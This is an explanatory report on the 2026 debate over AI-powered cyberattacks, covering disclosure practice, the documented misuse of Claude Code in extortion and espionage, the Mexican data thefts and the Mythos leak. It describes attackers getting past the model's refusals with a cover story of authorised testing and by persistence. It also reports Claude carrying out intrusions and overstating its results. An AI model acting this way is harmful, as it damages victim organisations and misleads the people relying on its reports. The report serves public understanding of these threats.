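# How the cybersecurity industry reacted to the spring 2026 warnings about AI attackers

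## Software flaws, exploits and AI agents

Cybersecurity is the work of keeping intruders out of computer systems and limiting the harm when they get in. In spring 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their upcoming models could find and exploit software flaws faster than before. Some security professionals took the warning seriously, including Shlomo Kramer of the security company Cato Networks, who told CNN that "the agentic attackers are coming". Others doubted it. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how people find and repair flaws, and what else an intruder needs besides a flaw.

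### From discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, formally defines the term as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Programming mistakes are the familiar cause, but poor settings, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems can also create vulnerabilities.

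Suppose a company sells a program for sending large files over the internet, and a hospital, a law firm and several thousand other customers use it. The program requires a password to access files, except on one forgotten page where a programmer left out the check years ago. Anyone who finds that page can read the files. Nobody has found it yet, so the flaw has done no harm, but it is in every customer's copy.

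When someone finds a software flaw, it should go through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, repair, public announcement and installation. The finder usually writes the report, the software's maker checks it and prepares a fix, and users such as hospitals have to install the fix. A coordinator may step in, for instance when several makers must repair the same flaw together.

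The finder may also tell nobody and use the flaw, or sell it to criminals or to a firm that supplies governments. Reporting a flaw honestly has carried risks too. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands acknowledge that researchers have faced threats for work done in good faith, and they urge software makers to promise not to sue. They also advise against keeping a flaw secret for long while the maker works on a fix, because somebody else may find it independently. AI could make that more likely, since two people who use similar models to examine the same program may well find the same flaw.

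To show that the flaw is real, the finder writes an exploit, which is working code or a sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability. In this case, a few lines of code that request the forgotten page and fetch one harmless file would be enough. A researcher would stop there, but a thief could run much the same code against every customer. Most real flaws are much harder to exploit. Writing a reliable exploit can take an expert weeks, and for some flaws nobody ever succeeds, so the number of vulnerabilities is a poor guide to the number of usable attacks.

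A zero-day is a software flaw that has no fix yet, either because its maker does not know of it or has not yet repaired it. The zero stands for the number of days the maker has had to repair it. People also use the word for an attack that exploits the flaw, as SC Magazine's *Zero Day* explains. A zero-day can stay useful to attackers for a long time. According to *DIB VDP MyteByte* (2026), a bulletin from the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), a state-linked group had been exploiting one in Cisco networking software since 2023. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, put the average start of exploitation at about seven days before the patch. That figure is a mean, so a few flaws that attackers have exploited in secret for years can make it much earlier than the typical case.

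In the invented case, the finder reports the flaw and the company writes a patch, a software update that repairs a vulnerability. The company releases the patch with a public notice and a CVE identifier, a standard label that anyone can use to look up the flaw. The flaw is then publicly known and no longer a zero-day. Some makers prefer to include the repair in an ordinary update without announcing it. CISA and its partners discourage this practice because customers are much less likely to install a fix they have not heard about. But disclosure can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see where the check was missing.

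From then on, it matters how quickly each customer acts. The patch gap is the time between when a flaw can first be exploited and when an organisation installs the fix, so each organisation has its own. The law firm's copy updates itself overnight, but the hospital's copy carries laboratory results around the clock, so the technicians want to test the update first and then wait for a quiet night. They also have other updates to install, and nobody remembers the second copy running in another building.

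Such delays are normal. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), a yearly study of data breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon, examined flaws on CISA's list of those already under attack. The median organisation had 16 of them to repair in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and a full repair took a median of 43 days. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* notes that attackers keep using a published flaw for as long as unpatched systems remain reachable on the internet.

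### How an intrusion unfolds

Getting through the forgotten page gives a thief the files on one server, but most intruders want more. *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a British leaflet for organisations, divides an attack into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. At the hospital, the intruders first survey the internet for copies of the file-transfer program, then deliver the exploit and breach the server. They spread to other machines, gathering passwords and taking over accounts with wider powers, until they reach the patient records or the systems that control everything else. They may then copy the records, spy quietly for months, or release ransomware, which scrambles an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment to restore them. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of the breaches it studied.

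Often one criminal group breaks in and passes the access to another, which spreads through the network and does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. That leaves human defenders no time to react to the hand-over. The change came from better organisation among criminals, and Mandiant still attributed most successful intrusions that year to human and systemic failures rather than to AI.

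The intruders might use a stolen password instead of the forgotten page. A member of staff may have typed a hospital password into a fake login page, or used it on a home computer infected with an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes how criminal brokers package such passwords and sell them to ransomware groups. An intruder with a valid password looks much like an employee, and no patch will keep that intruder out. Other intruders telephone the help desk. Persuading people by voice was the second most common way in among Mandiant's cases in 2025, at 11% of intrusions, behind exploits at 32%.

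The role of passwords depends on which stages of a breach are counted. Exploited flaws were the first step in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, and stolen or misused credentials, mainly passwords, were the first step in 13%. But Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method that it tracked this way. Part of the apparent decline in passwords as a first step also came from a change in categories; under the old ones, the share would have been 16%. Flaws matter even less once intruders are inside. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) highlights the finding that in 83% of incidents in which attackers gained wider powers over a system, they did so without exploiting a vulnerability.

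Verizon's cases run from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, so they don't measure its effect. They show that attackers have several ways to break in, and an AI that finds new flaws would speed up only one of them. An AI that could also try passwords and navigate an unfamiliar network would be a larger change.

### What an AI agent could speed up

A language model on its own produces text, including code, in reply to a request. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or browser. Ordinary software gives the model the goal, carries out each action the model proposes and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This cycle can run for hours. *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, issued by the Canadian Centre for Cyber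 Security with agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, describes such systems as able to plan, decide and act without human intervention.

Anthropic expects attackers to differ less in what they ask of a model than in their scaffolding, the software they build around the model so it can link one stage of an attack to the next. Defenders build scaffolding too. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a British trial in which one team checked government code with a chain of six agents, each reviewing and challenging the work of the one before. One agent lowered the rating of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person still checked every line and dealt with the false alarms.

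Kramer's phrase "agentic attacker" refers to an agent that carries out the steps of an attack itself, as a human intruder would, rather than a chatbot that tidies up a criminal's fraudulent email. In principle, an agent could help at nearly every stage of the hospital break-in. It could search for exposed copies of the program, read the code for a missing check and write the exploit. Once inside, it could sort through thousands of files for passwords and decide which machine to try next. Zeus Kerravala, an industry analyst, gives a similar list in SiliconANGLE's *Frontier AI raises the cybersecurity bar* (2026) and adds that work that once needed several specialists in sequence could become a single, faster process. Agents can also work on many targets at once, which a small criminal group cannot. They would help less with the parts of the business that depend on waiting for people, such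 as negotiating a ransom.

Evidence from before the spring suggests that AI gave attackers fairly ordinary help. The median attacker in Verizon's data had researched or used AI assistance for 15 documented techniques, but fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware involved rare techniques. At the start of 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that models could assist with many steps of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long sequence alone. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes the failures behind that judgement, including agents losing track of what they had already done. Both findings predate the models that prompted the spring debate.

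A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. If a model is open-weight, meaning its parameters are published, anyone can run it without these controls. How long restrictions on the strongest models can hold attackers back therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind them.

The same abilities serve defenders. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre discuss using AI to strengthen systems and spot attacks. If the file-transfer company's own agent finds the missing check first, the thief never gets a zero-day. But the hospital still has to install the patch, while an attacker can use a new exploit the same day without anyone's approval. If the agent finds a hundred other flaws, the hospital has a hundred more patches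 to install. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, was worried about this when he told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, as reported in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*.

### Who the industry is

"The industry" loosely refers to groups with different duties and sources of income, nearly all of which stood to gain or lose if customers and governments believed the warnings.

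A believable threat helps security vendors sell more. By August 2026 Cato Networks, Kramer's company, was offering a tool meant to predict an attacker's likely path through a customer's network and block it. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said another of its tools could protect customers against a newly published flaw in as little as 45 minutes. But vendors lose business if customers conclude that existing products cannot cope, or that an AI model could do the same job for less. AI developers also have a commercial stake, since companies that believe AI attackers are a threat have a reason to pay for AI defenses.

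Independent researchers look for flaws in other people's software, for bounties or credit. Better models make them faster but may also lower the price of their skill. Penetration testers, who break into a client's systems with permission and report how they did it, can expect more work from frightened clients. Firms that sell exploits to police forces and intelligence services are in a more awkward position because their exploits are valuable only while the flaws stay open. A model that finds the same flaws for the software's makers can wipe out that value.

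Commercial products contain open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse for free, and volunteers maintain much of it. If large companies take the threat seriously, these volunteers may get money and help finding mistakes in their code. They may also get far more bug reports than they can read in their spare time, some of them wrong.

A chief information security officer, the executive responsible for a company's defences, can use the threat to argue for staff and budget, but loses credibility if the attacks never come. An officer who dismisses the threat risks having to defend that decision after a breach.

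Government agencies gain attention and authority when people believe the threat is real, but they also take more of the blame if public systems are then breached. In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to repair the riskiest flaws first. One reason it gave was that AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Some agencies also have an interest in keeping flaws secret. The US National Security Agency helped write the guidance on reporting flaws to software makers, but it also spies on foreign networks, and an unreported flaw can be more useful for that than a repaired one.

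## Attacks and warnings before the Mythos leak, August 2025 to March 2026

### Extortion and espionage with Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its AI coding agent, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The Hacker News (2025) dated it to July. The criminal did not use ransomware. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

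Claude Code searched thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through the victims' networks. It read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, then drafted ransom notes that cited their financial figures and the regulations they might have broken. The criminal gave Claude Code a list of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing.

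Anthropic gave no figure for the AI's share of the work, and its accounts of who was in charge differ. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as OODA Loop reported. Three months later the company wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the same case. Both could be true if the AI worked at every stage while a person directed it, but Klein's description suggests a far more independent AI. Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*, a commentary by industry analysts, was closer to Klein's account and described AI orchestrating attacks "often without human intervention".

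On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced a case in which, it said, the AI had worked with much less direction. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic detected in mid-September and linked to the Chinese state. The group aimed Claude Code at roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

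A person chose each target. Software that the group had built then set several copies of Claude to work mapping the network, looking for flaws, and writing and testing exploits. Claude reported back and waited for approval before attacking, before using stolen passwords to go deeper into the network, and before the final removal of data. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In a shorter public summary, Anthropic put the number of important human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. The operators had posed as employees of a security firm running a defensive test, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them.

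Most of the operators' tools were ordinary open-source security testing programs. Claude's output also overstated its successes. It listed passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check the results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's summary first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

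Security researchers criticised the report almost at once. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to check their own systems for the same intruder. He also said that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* records that another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report a "marketing stunt". According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had taken up the warning that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun meant that AI companies were using fear to get rules that suited them. TechRadar's *Experts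 cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could.

Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks the AI had sped up or how often people had stepped in. That makes Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90% hard to interpret. Anthropic can see only what passes through Claude, so the estimate may miss work that the operators did elsewhere. It also leaves out the work of building the software that ran the campaign, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort. He said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", but thought it would have needed a team of about ten without AI. If he was roughly right, the main practical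 change was that the attackers needed fewer people.

Academics were divided too. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure and argued that existing scripts could have saved similar effort. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought Anthropic had probably overstated the autonomy, but found many details plausible and worrying. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was alarmed that an AI had largely coordinated them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where the company could watch them, and suspected that they wanted to be seen.

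### What OpenAI meant by "High"

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI warned about models it had not yet released. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that the company's models had improved at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would therefore plan as though each new model could reach "High" cybersecurity capability, a level defined in its rules for developing and releasing models. The headline of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) made this level sound like a general judgement of danger.

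Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations on a larger scale. It could do so either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Under the wording in the December post, a model qualified if it could produce working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex and stealthy intrusions. The second condition is looser than the framework's because the model only has to help with an intrusion, not automate it.

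The framework addresses severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of harm on that scale, and OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model would reach the next level, Critical, if it could find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Critical models require safeguards even during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

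OpenAI did not say when it expected the first High model. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main concern was the models' ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks easier. But he added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily", a much milder message than the headline. Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, thought the warning showed the need to focus on basic protections, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

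On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution, because the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful on X, where he called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). By August, the company could not rule out that an upcoming model would reach the Critical threshold, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

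### Firewalls and Mexican records

While OpenAI was preparing that release, a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, was using weaker tools on easier targets. The attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an investigation by Amazon's security researchers. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and an intruder can use its settings to find passwords and learn how the network is laid out.

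The attacker got into the FortiGate firewalls by trying common passwords. The owners had left the firewalls' management pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Amazon saw no exploitation of FortiGate vulnerabilities. In several organisations the attacker went on to reach the complete database of staff credentials and the backup systems, which criminals often target before they release ransomware.

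Amazon did not estimate what percentage of the work AI had done, but it found that the attacker had relied on at least two commercial AI services throughout to plan attacks, write tools and decide what to do next. Eyal Sela of the Israeli company Gambit Security told CNN that the attacker had used Claude and the Chinese-made DeepSeek (Gold and Lyngaas, 2026, *Anthropic's next model could be a 'watershed moment' for cybersecurity*). Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. When a target had installed its patches or closed the necessary connections, the AI's plans failed, and the attacker, unable to fix them, moved on to another target. AI had helped this person attack many more organisations, but had not made them much better at attacking a well-protected one. The basic protections Abbott advised would have stopped most of the attacks.

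Amazon could reconstruct all this because the attacker had left attack plans, stolen credentials and source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. Amazon also sells security products, and its post recommends several of them. Cybersecurity Dive dates the post to 20 February.

Five days later the thefts from Mexican government agencies became public. Gambit told Bloomberg that an unknown attacker had taken 150 gigabytes of data from bodies including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility. Bloomberg's story appears in Claims Journal as *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The stolen data included voter records, employee credentials and documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records. That is more than Mexico's population, so it cannot be a count of living people. Unlike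 the firewall break-ins, this operation exploited software flaws, at least 20 by Gambit's count.

Gambit published a fuller technical report in April. According to Live Science's summary, *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and...* (2026), a small group broke into nine agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity. The attackers sent more than 1,000 prompts, resulting in more than 5,000 commands. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to turn data from 305 internal servers into 2,597 reports, which they passed back to Claude.

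Gambit had found the attackers' conversations with Claude on the open internet, so it had the sort of detail that Easterly had found lacking in Anthropic's espionage report. The conversations also help answer Tentler's objection, because they show that the attackers had no special power over the model and kept trying until it complied often enough. When told to delete logs, Claude replied that legitimate testers document their actions instead of hiding them. Getting past its refusals took about 40 minutes, and it still refused some requests afterwards.

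Anthropic investigated, confirmed the misuse and banned the accounts, so Claude's involvement is better established than the list of victims. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's account, unless requests to analyse the stolen documents did not look like hacking. Gambit, which had been working out of public view, used the same day to launch publicly and announce $61 million in funding.

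In all four cases, investigators could see what the attacker had asked a model to do, because Anthropic ran the model and Amazon and Gambit found files that careless attackers had exposed. Someone who ran an open-weight model on a private machine and kept the files hidden would have left much less to find. The cases show what some attackers managed to do, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common such attacks were.

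### The RSA Conference forecasts

More than 43,500 people attended the RSA Conference, the security industry's annual meeting in San Francisco, in March 2026, according to Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026). Security vendors, whose shares had fallen in February, were advertising AI as the answer to every problem. Speakers were more worried. A panel from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warned that attackers were getting faster, according to BizTech's *RSAC 2026* (2026). The most specific forecasts came from three executives in CyberScoop's *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (2026). None of their published remarks mentions Mythos, the Anthropic model that a leak soon made famous.

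Kevin Mandia founded Mandiant and now runs Armadin. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, is now security chief at Corridor. Armadin and Corridor both sell AI security. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, leads the US cyber and technology risk business at the consultancy PwC. All three therefore stood to gain if customers believed them.

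They argued that AI had made finding flaws quick while repairing them remained slow. Stamos said AI developers already knew of thousands of flaws, found with their models' help, that they lacked the capacity to check or repair. One flaw, in the core of the Linux operating system, was so obscure that he was not sure how a human could have found it. Each new generation of models might find hundreds more in the same old code, so a software maker that cleared its backlog could soon have another. Stamos doubted that patching alone could solve this, and wanted the industry to rewrite its basic software in programming languages that rule out common mistakes.

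Leaving patches uninstalled would also become more dangerous. Turning a Microsoft patch into an exploit had required a sophisticated attacker, but Stamos expected an AI agent to do it within a day: "Patch Tuesday, exploit Wednesday." Verizon found that full repairs took a median of 43 days, so many organisations would be exposed for weeks. Adamski did not expect security chiefs to get much help from their employers. Boards were pressing them to adopt AI quickly, often to cut staff, while the compliance rules they had to satisfy stayed the same.

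Stamos said that finding flaws had "gone exponential", but writing exploits that could get past the protections in modern processors had not. His shortest forecast was for when that would change.

| Who | Forecast | Time limit given | Counted from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos | AI generates sophisticated exploits on demand | "maybe six months or a year" | September 2026 to March 2027 |
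| Stamos | Models may produce exploits as powerful as EternalBlue, a US government exploit that leaked in 2017 and spread the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks | Within a year | By March 2027 |
| Mandia | "A perfect storm for offense" | "the next year or two" | Until March 2027 or March 2028 |
| Stamos | An "insane" period of upheaval | "at least two to three years" | Until at least March 2028 or March 2029 |
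| Stamos | Defenders catch up, if the industry starts rewriting its code | Two years at the minimum | March 2028 at the earliest |
| Mandia | AI attackers built by defenders train effective automatic defences | "a few years out" | No fixed date |

Stamos also expected that "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" would have the abilities of an elite researcher once Chinese open-weight models matched the American models of March 2026. He gave no date, but CyberScoop described this as months away.

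Mandia's evidence came largely from his own company, Armadin, which had built AI agents that test customers' networks by breaking into them. He said the agents could evade the security software on a victim's machines in under an hour. When Armadin tested a Fortune 150 company with a strong security team, it found a way to run its own code or extract data in every application it tried. CyberScoop did not name the company or the flaws, so outsiders cannot check how serious the flaws were. Mandia also guessed that governments had so far shown less than half of their AI capability, which is even harder to verify.

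Even the forecasters thought some parts of an intrusion would take longer to automate. Stamos advised defenders to focus on stopping intruders from spreading through a network and staying there, because those steps were harder for AI than the initial break-in. Armadin's own chief offensive security officer, Evan Peña, told Gold and Lyngaas soon after the conference that models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but lacked a human hacker's sense of which of an organisation's data was most worth stealing. Anthropic's espionage report casts some doubt on both claims, because in the campaign it described, Claude had tested stolen passwords across the victims' internal systems, with human approval, and had sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy.

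## The Mythos leak and Shlomo Kramer's warning on CNN, March to April 2026

### The unpublished draft

Late on 26 March 2026, the business magazine Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone on the internet could read them, including a draft blog post announcing a model named Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, traced the mistake to the software Anthropic used to publish its website. The software made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed a setting, and nobody had changed it for these files. Reading them took some technical knowledge but no password or exploit.

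According to Quartz, Nolan identified the exposed data, and two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, assessed it at Fortune's request. Anthropic closed the data store after Fortune contacted it. The company blamed "human error" and said that its AI tools played no part and that the lapse did not involve customer data. In a second accident five days later, Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code, the agent that the extortionist and the spies of 2025 had used, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*.

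The draft about Mythos had two versions. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) explains that they differed only in the model's name, Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. Both described a model larger and more capable than Opus, until then Anthropic's strongest line, with "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Neither Fortune nor The Decoder reported the scores. The model was so expensive to run that Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before a general release.

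Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that the draft made two claims about security that alarmed people. It described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and it predicted a wave of models able to exploit vulnerabilities in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic could check the first claim by testing Mythos against other models, but the second was an undated forecast about models that did not yet exist, some of them from other companies. The forecast also did not specify whether defenders would fall behind in finding flaws, repairing them or noticing intruders.

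Anthropic planned to give selected organisations early access so that they could strengthen their code before AI attacks increased. This head start helps only if it is long enough for the patches to reach customers.

Anthropic was milder in public. Its spokesperson told Fortune that the model was "a step change" with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity", and that the company was being deliberate about how to release it, but did not repeat the forecast about defenders. Until the release on 7 April, the industry was largely arguing over a few sentences that Anthropic had not decided to publish, about a model that few outsiders could try. Investors reacted sooner, and shares in several large security vendors fell by more than 5% on 27 March, according to Sharecast News' *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026).

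### Private warnings to officials

On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately giving senior government officials a more alarming warning, that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". The draft had not said when the danger might arrive. An unnamed source with knowledge of the coming models told Jim VandeHei, Axios' chief executive, that such an attack could happen that year. Nobody can check afterwards whether attacks had become more likely without knowing how likely they were before, and Axios did not define a large-scale attack.

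The article also gave a reason why attacks might grow. A criminal group can recruit only so many skilled people, but an attacker with capable agents could expand by buying more computing power, and one person could run campaigns that once needed a team. The winter's firewall break-ins gave this argument some support. Axios instead cited an espionage case reported by Anthropic and overstated it, writing that the group had used agents to "autonomously hack roughly 30 global targets". Anthropic had reported only a handful of successes, with a person approving the important steps.

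Some of the danger that Axios described did not depend on Mythos. Employees were building their own agents, often at home, and connecting them to their employers' systems without realising that they were giving attackers a way in. Axios cited a poll by the trade publication Dark Reading in which 48% of security professionals ranked agentic AI as the top route of attack for 2026. Those respondents may have feared careless colleagues as much as criminals with agents.

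Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 14 April that an Anthropic official had confirmed the company briefed CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The newsletter's 21 April issue added that the briefings came before the model's release. Neither issue repeats the March story's claim that attacks had become much more likely, so that claim still rests on unnamed sources. CISA declined to comment on Mythos, and several people Axios approached would not discuss it because of a lawsuit over President Trump's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

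### Kramer's argument

Shlomo Kramer published his reading of the leak, *Mythos and Beyond* (Kramer, 2026), on Cato's website on 31 March. He had helped found two earlier security companies, Check Point (1993), a pioneer of the commercial firewall, and Imperva (2002). Kramer observed that attacks have depended on two kinds of human expertise. Vulnerability researchers find flaws and build tools to exploit them, and operators use those tools to break in. He expected software agents to take over both jobs and do them continuously, on many targets at once.

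Kramer predicted a "tsunami" of zero-days and newly published known flaws, along with large numbers of automated attackers to exploit them. The attackers matter more to his argument than the flaws. If only a few skilled operators can turn flaws into break-ins, new flaws give them more choice but do not let them attack many more victims. That limit disappears once AI agents can also do the operators' work.

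Many organisations protect their branches, data centres and remote sites with separate devices, such as firewalls and the gateways through which staff connect from home. Each device can detect only part of an attack, and somebody has to patch them all. The hospital technicians who forgot about the second copy of their file-transfer program had this problem on a small scale. Kramer thought people could barely manage such a scattered system already and would find it impossible once agents were attacking.

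Kramer gave no measurements and did not claim to have used Mythos, but other sources supported parts of his argument. Alex Stamos had said that month that AI was finding flaws faster than people could repair them. On the subject of scattered devices, Verizon's 2025 report found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws in edge devices, which sit where a network meets the internet, and that the median repair took 32 days. Cato Networks (2026) quoted those figures in a June press release.

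There was less evidence that agents could replace human operators. The models that the International AI Safety Report assessed had struggled with long attacks, and people had still directed the espionage campaign. Kramer was assuming that newer models would overcome these limits. He did not mention software makers using the same models to fix flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the early release described in Anthropic's draft.

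The firewall break-ins fit only half of Kramer's account. The devices were scattered, much as he feared, but the attacker got in by guessing passwords, so a surge of zero-days would have made no difference.

### What Cato was selling

Most of Kramer's post is about Cato's products. Cato carries its customers' network traffic through its own cloud and inspects it there, so it competes with makers of the separate devices that Kramer said could not cope. The post introduced "Agentic Security Researchers", two AI systems meant to do work that Cato's human researchers had done. One writes rules that block attempts to exploit newly published flaws. The other searches customers' traffic for early signs of an unknown attack and writes rules to stop it.

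Even if Kramer's forecast is right and separate devices are about to fail, Cato's cloud might not succeed, and he described no trial in which its agents had stopped an AI attacker. A blocking rule also works only on traffic that passes through Cato's network, and it leaves the flaw in place. The hospital would be safer while it waited for a quiet night to install the patch, but it would still have to install it.

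According to the post, there would be "zero time" between the publication of a flaw and protection for every customer. In the June press release the figure was 45 minutes, which Cato believed to be a world record. If the rules work as well as the company says, 45 minutes would still be much faster than weeks of patching. The figure applies only to published flaws, so it does not show how Cato would fare against the zero-days in Kramer's forecast.

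Cato had reasons to want attention that spring. Calcalist's *Cato Networks hits $350 million revenue run rate amid IPO uncertainty* reported in February that the company was growing by 43% a year but was not yet profitable and had postponed plans to go public. Investors were also worried that AI developers would take business from security vendors. Kramer therefore needed customers to believe that AI attackers were coming and that an AI model alone would not protect them. Cato also depended on the AI developers. The post advertised "close collaboration" with them, and Cato later announced in *Cato Advances Enterprise Defense, Joining the OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program* that it had joined an OpenAI partner programme.

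Any benefit to Cato Networks' business from the warning was small at first. *Cato Networks annual recurring revenue exceeds $415m*, published by Globes, reports that annual growth in recurring revenue was 42% in July, almost exactly the same as before the leak. Kramer's emphasis had changed by August, when Kramer (2026), in *The godfather of Israeli cybersecurity*, described control over companies' own agents as the "number one security challenge" for businesses.

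### The claim about hundreds of hackers

CNN brought the warning to a general audience in the week after the leak. Kramer told Gold and Lyngaas that this was "a watershed event in the history of cybersecurity". He was less confident about defence than in his post, where he had said Cato could eliminate the gap between exposure and protection. On CNN he compared defenders to people who must run as fast as they can "to stay in the same place".

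CNN opened its article by saying that the next wave of AI-powered attacks would be like nothing seen before, and presented this as Anthropic's message. The draft had made a narrower claim about what coming models would be able to do. CNN also wrote that OpenAI had warned of a "high" cybersecurity risk, loosely describing a capability level as a risk, as Axios' headline had in December.

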